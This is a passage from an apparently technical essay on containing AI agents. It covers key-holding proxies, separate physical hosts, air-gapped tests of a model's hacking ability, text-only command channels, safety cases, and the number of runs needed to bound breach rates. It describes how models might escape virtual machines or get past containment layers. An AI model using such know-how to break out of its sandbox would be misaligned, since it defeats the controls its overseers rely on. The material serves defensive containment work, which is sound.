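Outside the boundary, each agent should have access only to its own customer's data, through a proxy that holds the keys and limits which destinations the agent can reach. That proxy serves hostile guests, so it needs to be audited as thoroughly as the VMM. Customers who handle especially sensitive data should have their own cores or a separate physical host, because a software patch may not fully fix a processor leak.

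### A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability

In a hacking test, the model tries to break into systems, and it may be better at this than anyone who has audited the boundary. A laboratory should therefore give audits the most weight, provided they are recent and used tools as capable as the model being tested. A clean result from last year's model is weak evidence that the boundary will hold against this year's. But the best available auditor may be the model the laboratory wants to contain. The laboratory can have an older model audit the boundary first, fix what it finds, and then let the new model attack a copy of the boundary on a machine with no outside connection.

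A separate physical host makes the most sense here. An escape from the virtual machine then leads only to a computer with nothing on it, and no other guest shares its processor. The laboratory can copy the packages and practice targets onto the machine beforehand, so the test needs neither a package proxy nor real credentials. The laboratory should erase the machine after each test.

Complete separation is difficult, though, because a large model usually runs on a cluster of specialized processors elsewhere. The test machine has to receive the model's commands and return the results. The channel it uses for this should carry only text, with a fixed format and size limit, and the program at the other end belongs to the TCB.

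### Containment in a safety case

A laboratory may have to justify such an arrangement to people who didn't build it. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. A safety case for containment would have to name the model, the exact software and settings, the assumptions, and what happens if the boundary fails. *Airlock* and *Tracekit Box* already state much of this. Abdollahi and colleagues list the components they trust and say that they don't guarantee against misuse of a remote service the agent may use. Ghosh likewise says that his system controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them.

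Numerical claims need a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaches the boundary in fewer than 1% of runs, a laboratory would need about 300 independent runs without a breach, since

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

A run would count only if the agent seriously tried to get through the boundary, which excludes runs where it ignored the boundary or found an easier way out.

Testing two layers separately doesn't justify multiplying their probabilities of failure, because separate tests may miss a fault that the layers share. A better test gives the attacker control of the inner layer from the start, for example as administrator of the guest, and measures how often the outer layer holds. kvmCTF and Vercel set up their challenges this way. The laboratory could then claim only the outer layer's protection and treat the inner layer as a margin of safety. It would have to repeat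 at least part of the test whenever it changed the kernel, the proxy or the model.
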